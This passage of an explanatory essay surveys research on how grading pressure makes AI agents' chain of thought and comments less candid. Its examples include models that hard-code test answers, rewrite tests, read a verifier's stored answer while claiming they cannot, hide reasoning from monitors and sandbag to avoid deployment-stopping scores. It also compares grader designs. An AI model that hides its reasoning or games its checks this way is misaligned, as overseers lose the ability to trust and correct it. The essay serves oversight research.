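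The agent could avoid the penalty by changing what it wrote instead of what it did, as with the disguised comments in the four-attempt example.

The patch with the comment ending "Adjusting expectation" came from this training, so pressure on the chain of thought doesn't always make the agent's comments guarded too, though one patch isn't enough to tell how often it does.

### Penalising only the output

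Drori and colleagues (2025) tested the opposite case in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, an ICLR 2026 paper, by penalising only the output and checking whether the chain of thought changed too. Their first experiments used Qwen3-4B, the small model from Wong and colleagues' LeetCode runs, this time with a chain of thought.

In the single-turn experiment, the model read descriptions of objects, such as a shiny metal cube, and whether each one activated a detector. It then had to predict whether a new object would activate the detector and briefly explain its answer. The researchers penalised the word "detector" in the answer and explanation, but not in the chain of thought. In some runs, the word disappeared from the chain of thought completely.

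In the other experiment, the model worked in a terminal, which made the task closer to a coding agent's work. The model had to find the size of the largest island in a grid of digits and submit it to a program called `verifier.py`. But the researchers had changed the expected answer by a random amount, so the correct answer always failed. The model could pass only by editing the program or by reading the answer stored in it as `GROUND_TRUTH`. The model also wrote a short explanation of why it ran each command.

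These explanations are visible writing, and the researchers tested two penalties on them. When they penalised the phrase "ground truth" in the explanations, the phrase almost disappeared from the chain of thought too, and the model passed as many tasks as before. But the model typically wrote "answer" instead, and in a published example it still noted which answer the verifier expected. A monitor could understand that wording, so this result is only weak evidence that the model's reasoning became harder to monitor.

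The second penalty had a more worrying effect, because it also changed the model's chain of thought. GPT-4.1-mini read each explanation, without the command or the chain of thought, and penalised the model for talking about reading the verifier's code. Early in training, the model noted in its chain of thought that the stored value was 7, so the answer must be 7. Later, its chain of thought went back to counting squares in the grid and didn't mention the verifier. In most attempts, the model also claimed in its explanations that it couldn't read the verifier's code, in the same turn as it ran the command to read it. The researchers saw no such claims in runs without the penalty.

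The model also passed fewer tasks with this penalty (82.6%) than without it (93.8%). In a run four times as long, it passed 87%, and its chain of thought almost never mentioned reading the code. This suggests that more training may recover some of the lost performance without making the reasoning candid again, but it is only one run.

Two features of the experiment probably made spillover more likely. A model this small may barely distinguish between its thinking and its answer. And reading an answer from a file takes almost no reasoning, so the model could leave it out of the chain of thought and still cheat. A hack that took several steps to plan would be harder to leave out.

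### How a penalty reaches the chain of thought

Drori and colleagues propose two routes for spillover. Both are visible in the update rule of REINFORCE, the basic training method they used. Let *c* be the chain of thought, *y* the output, *T* the reward for the task and *J* the judge's reward or penalty. In simplified form, one attempt changes the model's weights by

*update* = (*T* + *J*) × [∇ log P(*c*) + ∇ log P(*y* | *c*)]

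The first ∇ term is the change in the weights that would make the chain of thought more likely, and the second is the change that would make the output after it more likely.

Grading the output can change the private reasoning, in part because the output depends on it. The judge scores only the output *y*, but its score *J* also multiplies the term for the reasoning *c* in the training update. If some thoughts tend to lead to high-scoring outputs, training makes those thoughts more common.

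Suppose, with invented numbers, that the date-parser agent always hard-codes the date. It admits the shortcut in a comment 80% of the time after a candid thought, such as "returning that date directly will do", and 20% of the time after a bland one. As in the four-attempt example, a disguised hack scores 3.5 and an admitted one 0.5. Attempts with candid thoughts therefore average 1.1 and those with bland thoughts 2.9, although the judge never reads the thoughts.

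The other route exists because the same weights produce both the answer and the chain of thought. A penalty that makes the model less likely to write "detector" in its answer changes those weights, so the word also becomes less likely in the chain of thought, unless the model has learned to treat the two differently.

The developer can address the first route by removing *J* from the term for the chain of thought, so that thoughts earn credit only for completing the task. In the date-parser example, candid and bland thoughts would then both earn 3.5. The developer can address the second route by using separate models, one to write the chain of thought (the "mind") and one to write the output (the "face").

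In the detector experiment, using separate models alone sometimes kept the word in the chain of thought, but results varied widely between runs. The researchers see the remaining spillover as some evidence for the first route, because the mind still received the judge's penalty. They report in the full paper that their remedies gave a better combination of monitorability and task performance than ordinary training.

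A second model also takes more computing power. In the terminal experiment, training took 30% longer when both models were the same size, though a smaller face model might reduce the extra time.

### Anthropic's accidental grading

The experiments with Qwen3-4B applied strong pressure to a small model, while the accidents at Anthropic and OpenAI involved much larger models and weaker or less certain pressure.

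At Anthropic, a technical error let reward code read Mythos Preview's chain of thought in about 8% of its training episodes. In some cases, preference models, which score the quality of responses, could read it too. The error affected tasks in graphical interfaces, office work and a small set of scientific and mathematical environments. It also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

Anthropic doesn't know how much this changed the model's reasoning. In one test, it replaced the model's thinking on math problems with a paraphrase, and performance didn't suffer. This suggests the model wasn't hiding useful information in unusual wording. But the test can't detect thoughts the model left out, and omission was the problem in Drori and colleagues' experiment.

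Another test, SHADE-Arena, measures whether a model can complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. In runs with long chains of thought, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic calls this a modest but notable change in the model's ability to control what it writes in its chain of thought. The error might have contributed, but Mythos Preview is also more capable, and the previous model, Opus 4.6, had the same error in its training.

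The error also makes the `No_macro_used` case harder to interpret. In that case, the model's chain of thought never mentioned a grader. The task involved macros, so it may have been office work, one of the exposed categories. If so, the model might have learned not to mention graders because they could read its chain of thought. Anthropic doesn't make this connection, and the model might have left graders out even without the error.

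Fixing the error wouldn't remove all the earlier pressure. Early in its training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of previous Claude models, which had learned from still older models. According to Anthropic, some of the oldest models had incentives to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Filters with access to the chain of thought also selected some of the transcripts, and this filtering is the other exception to the company's policy.

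### OpenAI's accident and Redwood's assessment

OpenAI made a similar mistake, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, which assesses OpenAI's own disclosure. During part of the training of several recent models, language-model graders could read the models' chain of thought. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts. OpenAI discovered the problem after it built a system to detect such exposure and ran it on past training runs.

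OpenAI concluded that the exposure probably did little damage. Access to the chain of thought had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour, such as whether it is deceiving someone. The company repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on its score, but didn't repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

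OpenAI also tested how much grading it takes to change a chain of thought, for example to make it sound more confident. None of the amounts it tried changed the properties it studied. All but one of the experiments exposed more samples to grading than the training of any affected model did.

Redwood Research mostly agrees with OpenAI. The reviewer writes that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused him. His main reservation is that OpenAI's tests could miss a small effect on something rare but important.

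In a hypothetical example from the review, GPT-5.4 Thinking mentions power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader lowers the score only in those. That would be 0.1% of 1.5%, or 15 attempts per million. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake.) The effect on average scores would be too small to notice, and the rest of the chain of thought would look the same.

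But frontier training runs are very large. If this one used ten trillion tokens, as the review supposes it might have, 15 in a million would still be 150 million tokens. The model could learn from these to stop mentioning the goals without giving them up. It is unclear whether that much training would be enough, because different properties of a chain of thought may change at different speeds.

The reviewer estimates about a 3% chance that the accident made these models suppress mentions of power-seeking or similar concerns. Even if it did, he expects that a monitor reading the chain of thought would usually still notice if the model tried something harmful. The bigger problem would be losing evidence about the model's goals before it acted on them.

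He also thinks spillover from ordinary grading of outputs could plausibly have affected monitorability more than this accident did. OpenAI's general work on monitorability is useful evidence, although it wasn't designed to measure spillover. If grading outputs strongly suppressed candid reasoning, monitorability should fall as reinforcement learning continues. OpenAI found no meaningful decline at its current scale of training.

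Despite that average, monitorability fell on some tasks that needed little reasoning, where the chain of thought became shorter during training. This is consistent with the terminal experiment, in which the model stopped writing about something it could do without much thought. Spillover may therefore be small for long plans, which an agent has to work out somewhere, but larger for brief statements of motive.

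### Current policies and checks

Both companies still aim to keep the chain of thought out of the reward. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a note to Claude Opus 4.5's system card saying it was still not training on the model's chain of thought. Four months later, it disclosed the error in the training of three newer models.

A policy doesn't guarantee that the training code follows it. Redwood Research praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of training, but OpenAI later disclosed an accident of its own. In its review of Anthropic's mistakes, Redwood suggested that someone read 100 random examples of what the reward code receives. The table shows how likely such a sample is to include at least one exposed chain of thought.

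| Exposure | Share of training attempts | Chance that 100 random samples include one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 8% | Over 99.9% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | About 78% |
| A separate, earlier error in Claude Opus 4.6 | Under 0.01% | Under 1% |

The check would almost certainly have found the largest error, if the reader knew what to look for. It would probably have missed the smallest error, which was concentrated near the end of training and might still have affected the model's behaviour. Redwood also suggests an automated test that changes only the chain of thought and checks whether the reward changes.

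Outsiders can check some of the results because OpenAI has published many of its monitorability tests and added results for GPT-5.4 Thinking and several earlier models to their system cards. But these tests measure how useful a chain of thought is to a monitor, so they can't identify which part of training made it less useful. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) adds another possible cause, a reward that doesn't match what the developer wants.

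Developers may be able to repair some of the damage. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained three models with degraded chains of thought to increase the mutual information between their reasoning and their output. Mutual information measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The training restored most or all of the lost monitorability, and it made unsafe behaviour easier to predict in undamaged models.

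The method may do less to reveal motives, because a chain of thought can make an action easy to predict without including the reason for it. For example, the thought "return 29 February 2024 directly" would help a reader predict the date-parser agent's code, but it leaves out that the agent only wants to pass the test.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published a rule for reasoning that an agent writes in comments, scratch files or tool-call arguments. Anthropic's warning about private-sounding thoughts in messages to users comes close, as does Pachocki's remark about models that mix reasoning with tool use. Redwood's automated test wouldn't catch this kind of exposure either. If the date-parser agent reasons in a code comment, the judge reads that comment, so changing the agent's chain of thought may not change the reward.

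## What should a grader be shown, and what should it reward?

A developer setting a rule for comments, notes and commit messages has to decide which of them the grader reads and how the grader's score affects the agent. There are five main designs, some of which can be combined. The developer can show the grader the whole run, remove the agent's prose first, keep the prose but check each claim against evidence, show the prose only to a monitor that doesn't affect the reward, or reward an honest report separately from the task.

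### Showing the judge the whole run

Some faults don't show in the agent's final answer, so a judge needs the rest of the run to find them. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested this with a simulated customer-support desk. Mohammadi started with scripted runs that handled each request correctly, then put a single fault into copies of them, such as issuing a refund without checking that the customer was eligible. Four of the six types of fault left the final reply unchanged.

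A 14-billion-parameter judge that read only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these hidden faults, depending on the type. But it flagged the matching correct runs just as often, because the text it read was identical. Mohammadi therefore recommends reporting

*paired discrimination* = *share of faulty runs flagged* − *share of matching correct runs flagged*

which was zero for all four types. When the same model saw every step and had instructions to check each one, it flagged all 200 hidden faults and none of the 100 correct runs. The instructions mattered as well as the access. In a later experiment, a judge that saw every step but had to assess only the reply scored 0.69, against 1.00 for one told to check the steps.

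Even the step-checking judge rarely checked the agent's own claims. In some runs, the agent did everything correctly but then added an invented promise to its reply. The judge caught one of the four invented sentences all eight times it appeared, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs. One reply claimed that the agent had cancelled a subscription that nothing in the run had mentioned, and the judge passed it after reviewing all six steps.

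The judge in this experiment was a small model, and a stronger one would probably do better. The faults were also artificial. When a model handled 60 requests itself, the step-checking judge flagged only 6 of the 13 runs that an automatic checker had marked as faulty. Still, the invented promises show that a judge given the agent's claims along with the evidence may not compare the two.

### Removing the agent's prose

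If the judge never reads the prose, the agent can't gain from a confident comment or lose from an honest one. In the four-attempt example, all four cheats would then earn the same reward.

Hiding an agent's comments and narration from a grader also hides honest prose that helps it judge. Judges of code were slightly more accurate with comments than without, and judges of computer-use runs recognised fewer successes when they couldn't read the narration. Deleting comments also doesn't remove the claims an agent makes in variable names and printed messages.

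*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes close to a direct test. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on programming problems, giving it up to three rounds of writing code and reading test results. The prompt told the model to make the tests pass by any means, and the model's shortcuts included rewriting the tests and hard-coding the expected outputs. The researchers then compared several penalties for cheating.

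One penalty came from a classifier that scored the words in the final files. It initially scored cheats above honest solutions 96% of the time, but after 240 training steps it did so only 14% of the time, far worse than chance. By then, the model's cheats contained few comments. Cheats made up 46% of its passing solutions in training.

Another classifier used the structure of the code and checked whether the tests' inputs and outputs appeared in it. It took the structure from the program's syntax tree, which in Python leaves out comments. The model didn't learn to evade this classifier in 240 steps, and cheating stayed at 1.2%. This supports using a grader that ignores comments, at least for blunt cheats. But the judge that labelled the cheats also saw a comparison of syntax trees, which may have made the classifier look better than it would on subtler cheats.

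### Checking each claim against evidence

A judge can also keep the prose and check its claims. Yang and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to build FaithDetector, which splits an agent's report into claims, compares each with the session record up to that point, and returns a verdict with the relevant evidence.

On 2,356 claims from real reports, FaithDetector caught 87% of the unfaithful ones, while the same model given only a one-line request to find unfaithful claims caught 60%. FaithDetector also wrongly flagged fewer faithful claims, 2.2% against 4.2%. In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll" when users had to press a button to load more items, and only FaithDetector flagged the claim.

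Yang and colleagues tested FaithDetector as a detector, not as a training reward. Its false alarms could matter more in training, because they add up across a report. The reports had about six checked claims each, so if false alarms were independent, about 12% of fully honest reports would be flagged at least once. An agent penalized for every flag could also learn to make fewer or vaguer claims. A developer could counter this by requiring each report to cover certain points, such as which tests ran and what remains unfinished.

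The judge also needs a rule for what counts as evidence. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent write a checking program for each task before anyone attempted the task. The agent's instructions began by listing what the program could read, such as the messages and the database before and after a run. Every check had to be based on items from that list. If nothing on the list could show whether an attempt met a requirement, the program had to leave that requirement unchecked.

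Where a change in the database could settle a question, it overrode the transcript, which Zhang and colleagues consider the easiest evidence to fake.

Veritas adds the evidence list, a library of unstated rules and some principles for writing checks to OpenCode, an existing coding agent. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, these additions raised agreement with the benchmarks' official verdicts from 0.56 to 0.79 on customer-service tasks, from 0.68 to 0.72 on SWE-bench Verified and from 0.34 to 0.47 on terminal tasks. Some of the improvement may have little to do with better judgment, since ordinary coding agents often failed to deliver a checking program for the terminal tasks.

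Claim checking also depends on a complete record. In *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026) had seven models judge the same runs with all the steps visible and again with some hidden. To hide steps, they merged several into one higher-level action, hid work behind a helper agent, or replaced part of the earlier history with a marker.

| What the judge could no longer see | Correct verdicts that became wrong or missing |
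|---|---|
| Steps merged into one action | 31.0% |
| Work done by a helper agent | 30.9% |
| Earlier history | 20.3% |

Restoring the steps recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts, which is good evidence that the missing steps caused most of the failures. The table includes only verdicts that were initially correct. Some wrong verdicts may have become right, so overall accuracy probably fell by less than the table shows.

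When judges that gave a direct verdict failed, it was mostly because the verdict was wrong, while judges that had to cite evidence more often declined to give a verdict. Declining is reasonable when the evidence is missing, but the attempt still needs a reward in training. Counting a missing verdict as a failure takes reward away from an agent that honestly used a helper, but an agent can earn reward by hiding its work if the developer counts it as a pass. The safest option is for the developer to keep the full record and let the judge request the missing steps.

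### Leaving the prose to a monitor

A monitor that doesn't affect the reward can read everything without giving the agent a direct incentive to change its wording to avoid detection. Anthropic uses its reward-hacking monitor this way.

In *HACKTRACE*, after the model had learned to evade the word-based penalty, a monitor not used in its training still flagged 96% of its cheats. This monitor read the model's internal activity, so the result may not hold for one that reads text. In Wong and colleagues' LeetCode runs, three judges not used to set the reward still lost about a third of their accuracy. A monitor kept out of training is probably most reliable when it reads something different from what the training judge reads.

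The drawback is that cheating is still rewarded. Without a penalty, between 82% and 91% of passing solutions in Jiang and colleagues' experiments were cheats. The developer still has to act on the flags, for example by fixing the tests that the agent exploited. If the developer instead discards flagged attempts or picks the model with the fewest flags, the monitor starts to influence which attempts or models are kept, and some of the pressure to evade it returns.

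### Rewarding an honest report separately

An agent that loses reward for admitting a hack has a reason to hide it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to remove that incentive. After answering, the model receives a system message requesting a second output, the confession, in which it lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties.

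A separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy. That score applies only to the confession, and what the model admits there doesn't change the reward for its answer. A model that cheats can therefore keep the reward for cheating and get more for admitting it.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misconduct. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases, including those where it behaved well in the total. If it misbehaved in half of all cases, for example, it would have failed to confess in about 9% of those.

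OpenAI also tested whether the confessions would stay truthful if their judge was easy to fool. The model had to write sentences of set lengths, and a weak model judged both the answer and the confession. The model learned to put labels such as "(12)" after sentences that didn't have twelve words, much like the false `No_macro_used` label. The judge became worse at noticing failures in the answers, but the confessions became more accurate and by the end disclosed nearly all of the failures.

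Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain this with a comparison of expected rewards. Honesty pays when

P(judge accepts a true admission) > P(judge accepts a false denial)

A model that has hacked a test can usually point to the line that did it, and checking one admitted fault is easier than searching for every possible fault. The model could still fool the weak judge, but it could satisfy the judge more easily by telling the truth.

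By the same argument, confessions are probably less reliable about motives, since a model can point to a hard-coded line but not to its reason for writing it. A follow-up result fits this. With an improved version of the training, the model admitted misconduct more clearly on most tests but apparently got worse on one for sandbagging. In most of those cases, it admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't say it was trying to avoid a score that would stop its deployment. Barak and colleagues call these cases borderline.

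A confession also covers only what the model is asked about. In OpenAI's early comparison, a monitor that read confessions often did worse than one that read the chain of thought, though confessions helped on some tests.

Just asking for a report is less effective than these results might suggest. In *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, Rocchia (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol 100 invented logs in which a database query had never returned. The model had to answer a question that depended on the missing data and add a record with a section for anything unresolved. In two runs, it declared in 70 and 71 of the records that nothing was unresolved. In the second run, 70 answers left out the problem, and none of their accompanying records mentioned it.

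The model could recognise the problem, since it said yes for every log when asked directly in a preliminary check whether any data was missing. A specific question after the work may therefore be more useful than a blank section in a form. When Rocchia added "Be honest in your response" instead of asking for a record, omissions fell from 73 to 9 in 100, although most answers still used the old data with a caveat. The experiment doesn't test OpenAI's method, because the model hadn't been trained to confess and wrote the record together with its answer.

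Admissions can also be false. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) includes a specific, sinister-sounding confession from a control model that had none of the faults the researchers had planted in other models. The reward for an admission therefore has to depend on whether it is accurate.

It is also unclear whether honesty learned this way lasts when the model thinks nobody is grading it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tested a late training checkpoint from OpenAI's o3 family. The checkpoint broke promises in 9% of cases when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and much more often when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task.

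OpenAI's method trains the same weights the model uses for its ordinary work. *Split Personality Training* (2026) instead trains the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that stays off while the main model works. So training the reporter can't change the main model's behaviour, which removes one possible source of spillover.

### Penalties for dishonesty in HACKTRACE

*HACKTRACE* compares penalties based on self-reports with penalties based on internal states, but both depend on the model's internal activity, and neither uses anything the agent admits. For the self-report penalty, the researchers add the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and a fixed answer, "Yes", to the agent's finished code. A classifier then reads the model's internal activity at the end of that answer. The other penalty is based on the model's internal activity while it writes the code.

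The reward was

*reward* = *R* − λψ

where *R* is 1 if the visible tests pass and 0 otherwise, ψ is the classifier's score from 0 to 1, and λ is the size of the penalty. The next table gives the share of passing solutions that were cheats in one of the training set-ups.

| Size of penalty (λ) | No penalty | Activity while coding | Activity after the honesty question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 81.6% | 2.7% | 4.4% |
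| 1 | 81.6% | 29.8% | 38.8% |
| 0.5 | 81.6% | 81.3% | 52.5% |

The size of the penalty mattered more than its source. With λ at 0.5, a cheat that passes the tests gets a reward of at least 0.5, even if the classifier is certain it is a cheat, while an honest failure gets at most 0. Large penalties removed this advantage, and penalties from both sources then worked.

The penalties for cheating also more than tripled the share of attempts that passed honestly, from 8% to 27–29%. But even with a strong penalty, only 16–17% of attempts passed honestly and also passed a hidden set of tests, so a grader that penalizes cheating still needs a good test of the work.

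### Comments as part of the product

A strong objection to having the grader ignore comments is that they are part of what the user asked for. Reviewers rely on comments and commit messages, and the quality of both may decline if the grader ignores them. Training wouldn't consistently discourage useful comments, but nothing would keep them from disappearing as the model's other habits changed.

Separate scores can solve this. One judge can check, without reading the comments, whether the code works, and another can check whether the comments would give a reviewer an accurate understanding of the code.

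*AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov et al., 2026) is a benchmark that gives coding agents six separate scores. It has 16 scenarios, each with two simulated users. Language-model judges give five of the scores, for the end result, following instructions, avoidable mistakes, how pleasant the agent is to work with, and its use of tools. The sixth comes from automatic checks, such as running tests. Some of these checks search the code for a pattern, and one of them can delete comments first so that a comment doesn't count as code.

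The separate scores can show differences that the average doesn't. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had almost the same average in Anthropic's Claude Code (70.1) as in an agent made by Explyt, the company behind the benchmark (70.2). But it passed more of the automatic checks in Claude Code (90.6% against 81.2%) and had a much lower tool-use score there (58 against 83).

AgentLens has no score for comments or commit messages. Developers can add one, but they would need to check that it measured something the other scores don't. Across 15 systems, the five judge scores had correlations of 0.68 to 0.96 with each other and 0.40 to 0.69 with the automatic checks. The judge scores may be so closely correlated because good agents are good at most things, or because a judge's general impression affects every score it gives.

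A score for writing would probably also depend more on the choice of judge. When GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 judged each other's runs as well as their own, they disagreed on the winner in 23% of comparisons. In most of those disagreements, each judge preferred the model from its own family. Pleasantness was the score most affected.

Scoring the code and the writing separately helps only if the developer keeps the scores separate in training. If the reward is their average, a polished comment can make up for broken code. The developer could instead count the writing score only when the code passes, and reward honest reports of failure separately.

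### Grading the date-parser run

The five designs treat the lines of the date-parser run differently. The table is for a judge that doesn't see the thinking block and has no test for other leap years.

| Design | Counts for the agent | Counts against the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Whole run | "12 passed"; also the commit message and final report, if the judge believes them | The hard-coded date, and the comment and `TODO.md` note that draw attention to it |
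| Prose removed | "12 passed" | The hard-coded date |
| Claims checked | "12 passed"; the comment, which is accurate | The hard-coded date; "Fix leap-year parsing" and "Leap-year dates now parse correctly", which the code contradicts |
| Prose left to a monitor | "12 passed" | The hard-coded date, if the main judge notices it. The comment and note may raise a flag but cost no reward |
| Separate honesty reward | Task: "12 passed". Honesty: an admission that the date is hard-coded | Task: the hard-coded date. Honesty: a report that repeats the claim of a full fix |

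The printed "All tests passed" shouldn't count under any design. The `TODO.md` note is a plan, so a claim checker has nothing to verify unless the agent later claims to have carried it out.

The comment "other leap years still fail" is harder to check. It is true, but the agent never tested another leap year, so a judge that accepted only tool results would mark an honest admission as unsupported. The judge should be able to read the code or run the parser on "2020-02-29". It could also require less evidence for admissions of failure than for claims of success.

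For this run, the best combination is probably a judge that runs extra tests and ignores the comments, a separate check of the commit message and final report, and a monitor that reads everything. The shortcut would fail the extra tests, and the agent would lose nothing by admitting to it.

### What an evaluation should disclose

Readers can't interpret a judge's score without knowing what the judge read. A published evaluation should disclose which channels the judge received, whether they still contained comments and narration, and whether the score affected training. Recent work varies in how clearly it reports these details.

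| Work | What the judge or verifier read | Comments in code | Use of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohammadi | The request and reply, or every step | None, since the runs contain no code | Evaluation; the agent was a script |
| Podivilov and colleagues | The full run, including messages, file edits and command results | Present in the files | Product testing, including a nightly check |
| Zhang and colleagues | Listed for each benchmark | Present in the repository, but tests skip them | Evaluation, and choosing changes to Veritas |
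| Jiang and colleagues, *HACKTRACE* | The problem, tests, final files and test results | Presumably present in the files | The judge's labels trained the classifiers that set the penalties |
| OpenAI, on confessions | The confession; the announcement doesn't list what else | Not mentioned | Reward for the confession only |

These works mostly explain what their judges read but give little attention to comments. Readers usually know only that the judge received whole files, and have to infer that these included the comments.

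The *HACKTRACE* entry shows how a judge can affect the reward without setting it directly. A judge that is lenient towards well-commented cheats would label some of them honest. Classifiers trained on those labels could learn the same leniency, which would then affect the reward.

Developers should also disclose what the reward code received, not just what they intended it to receive, since the two differed in the accidents at Anthropic and OpenAI. For the date-parser agent, it could be enough to say that the judge read the changed files with their comments, the commands and their results, the commit message and the final report, but not the thinking block, and that its score was the training reward.
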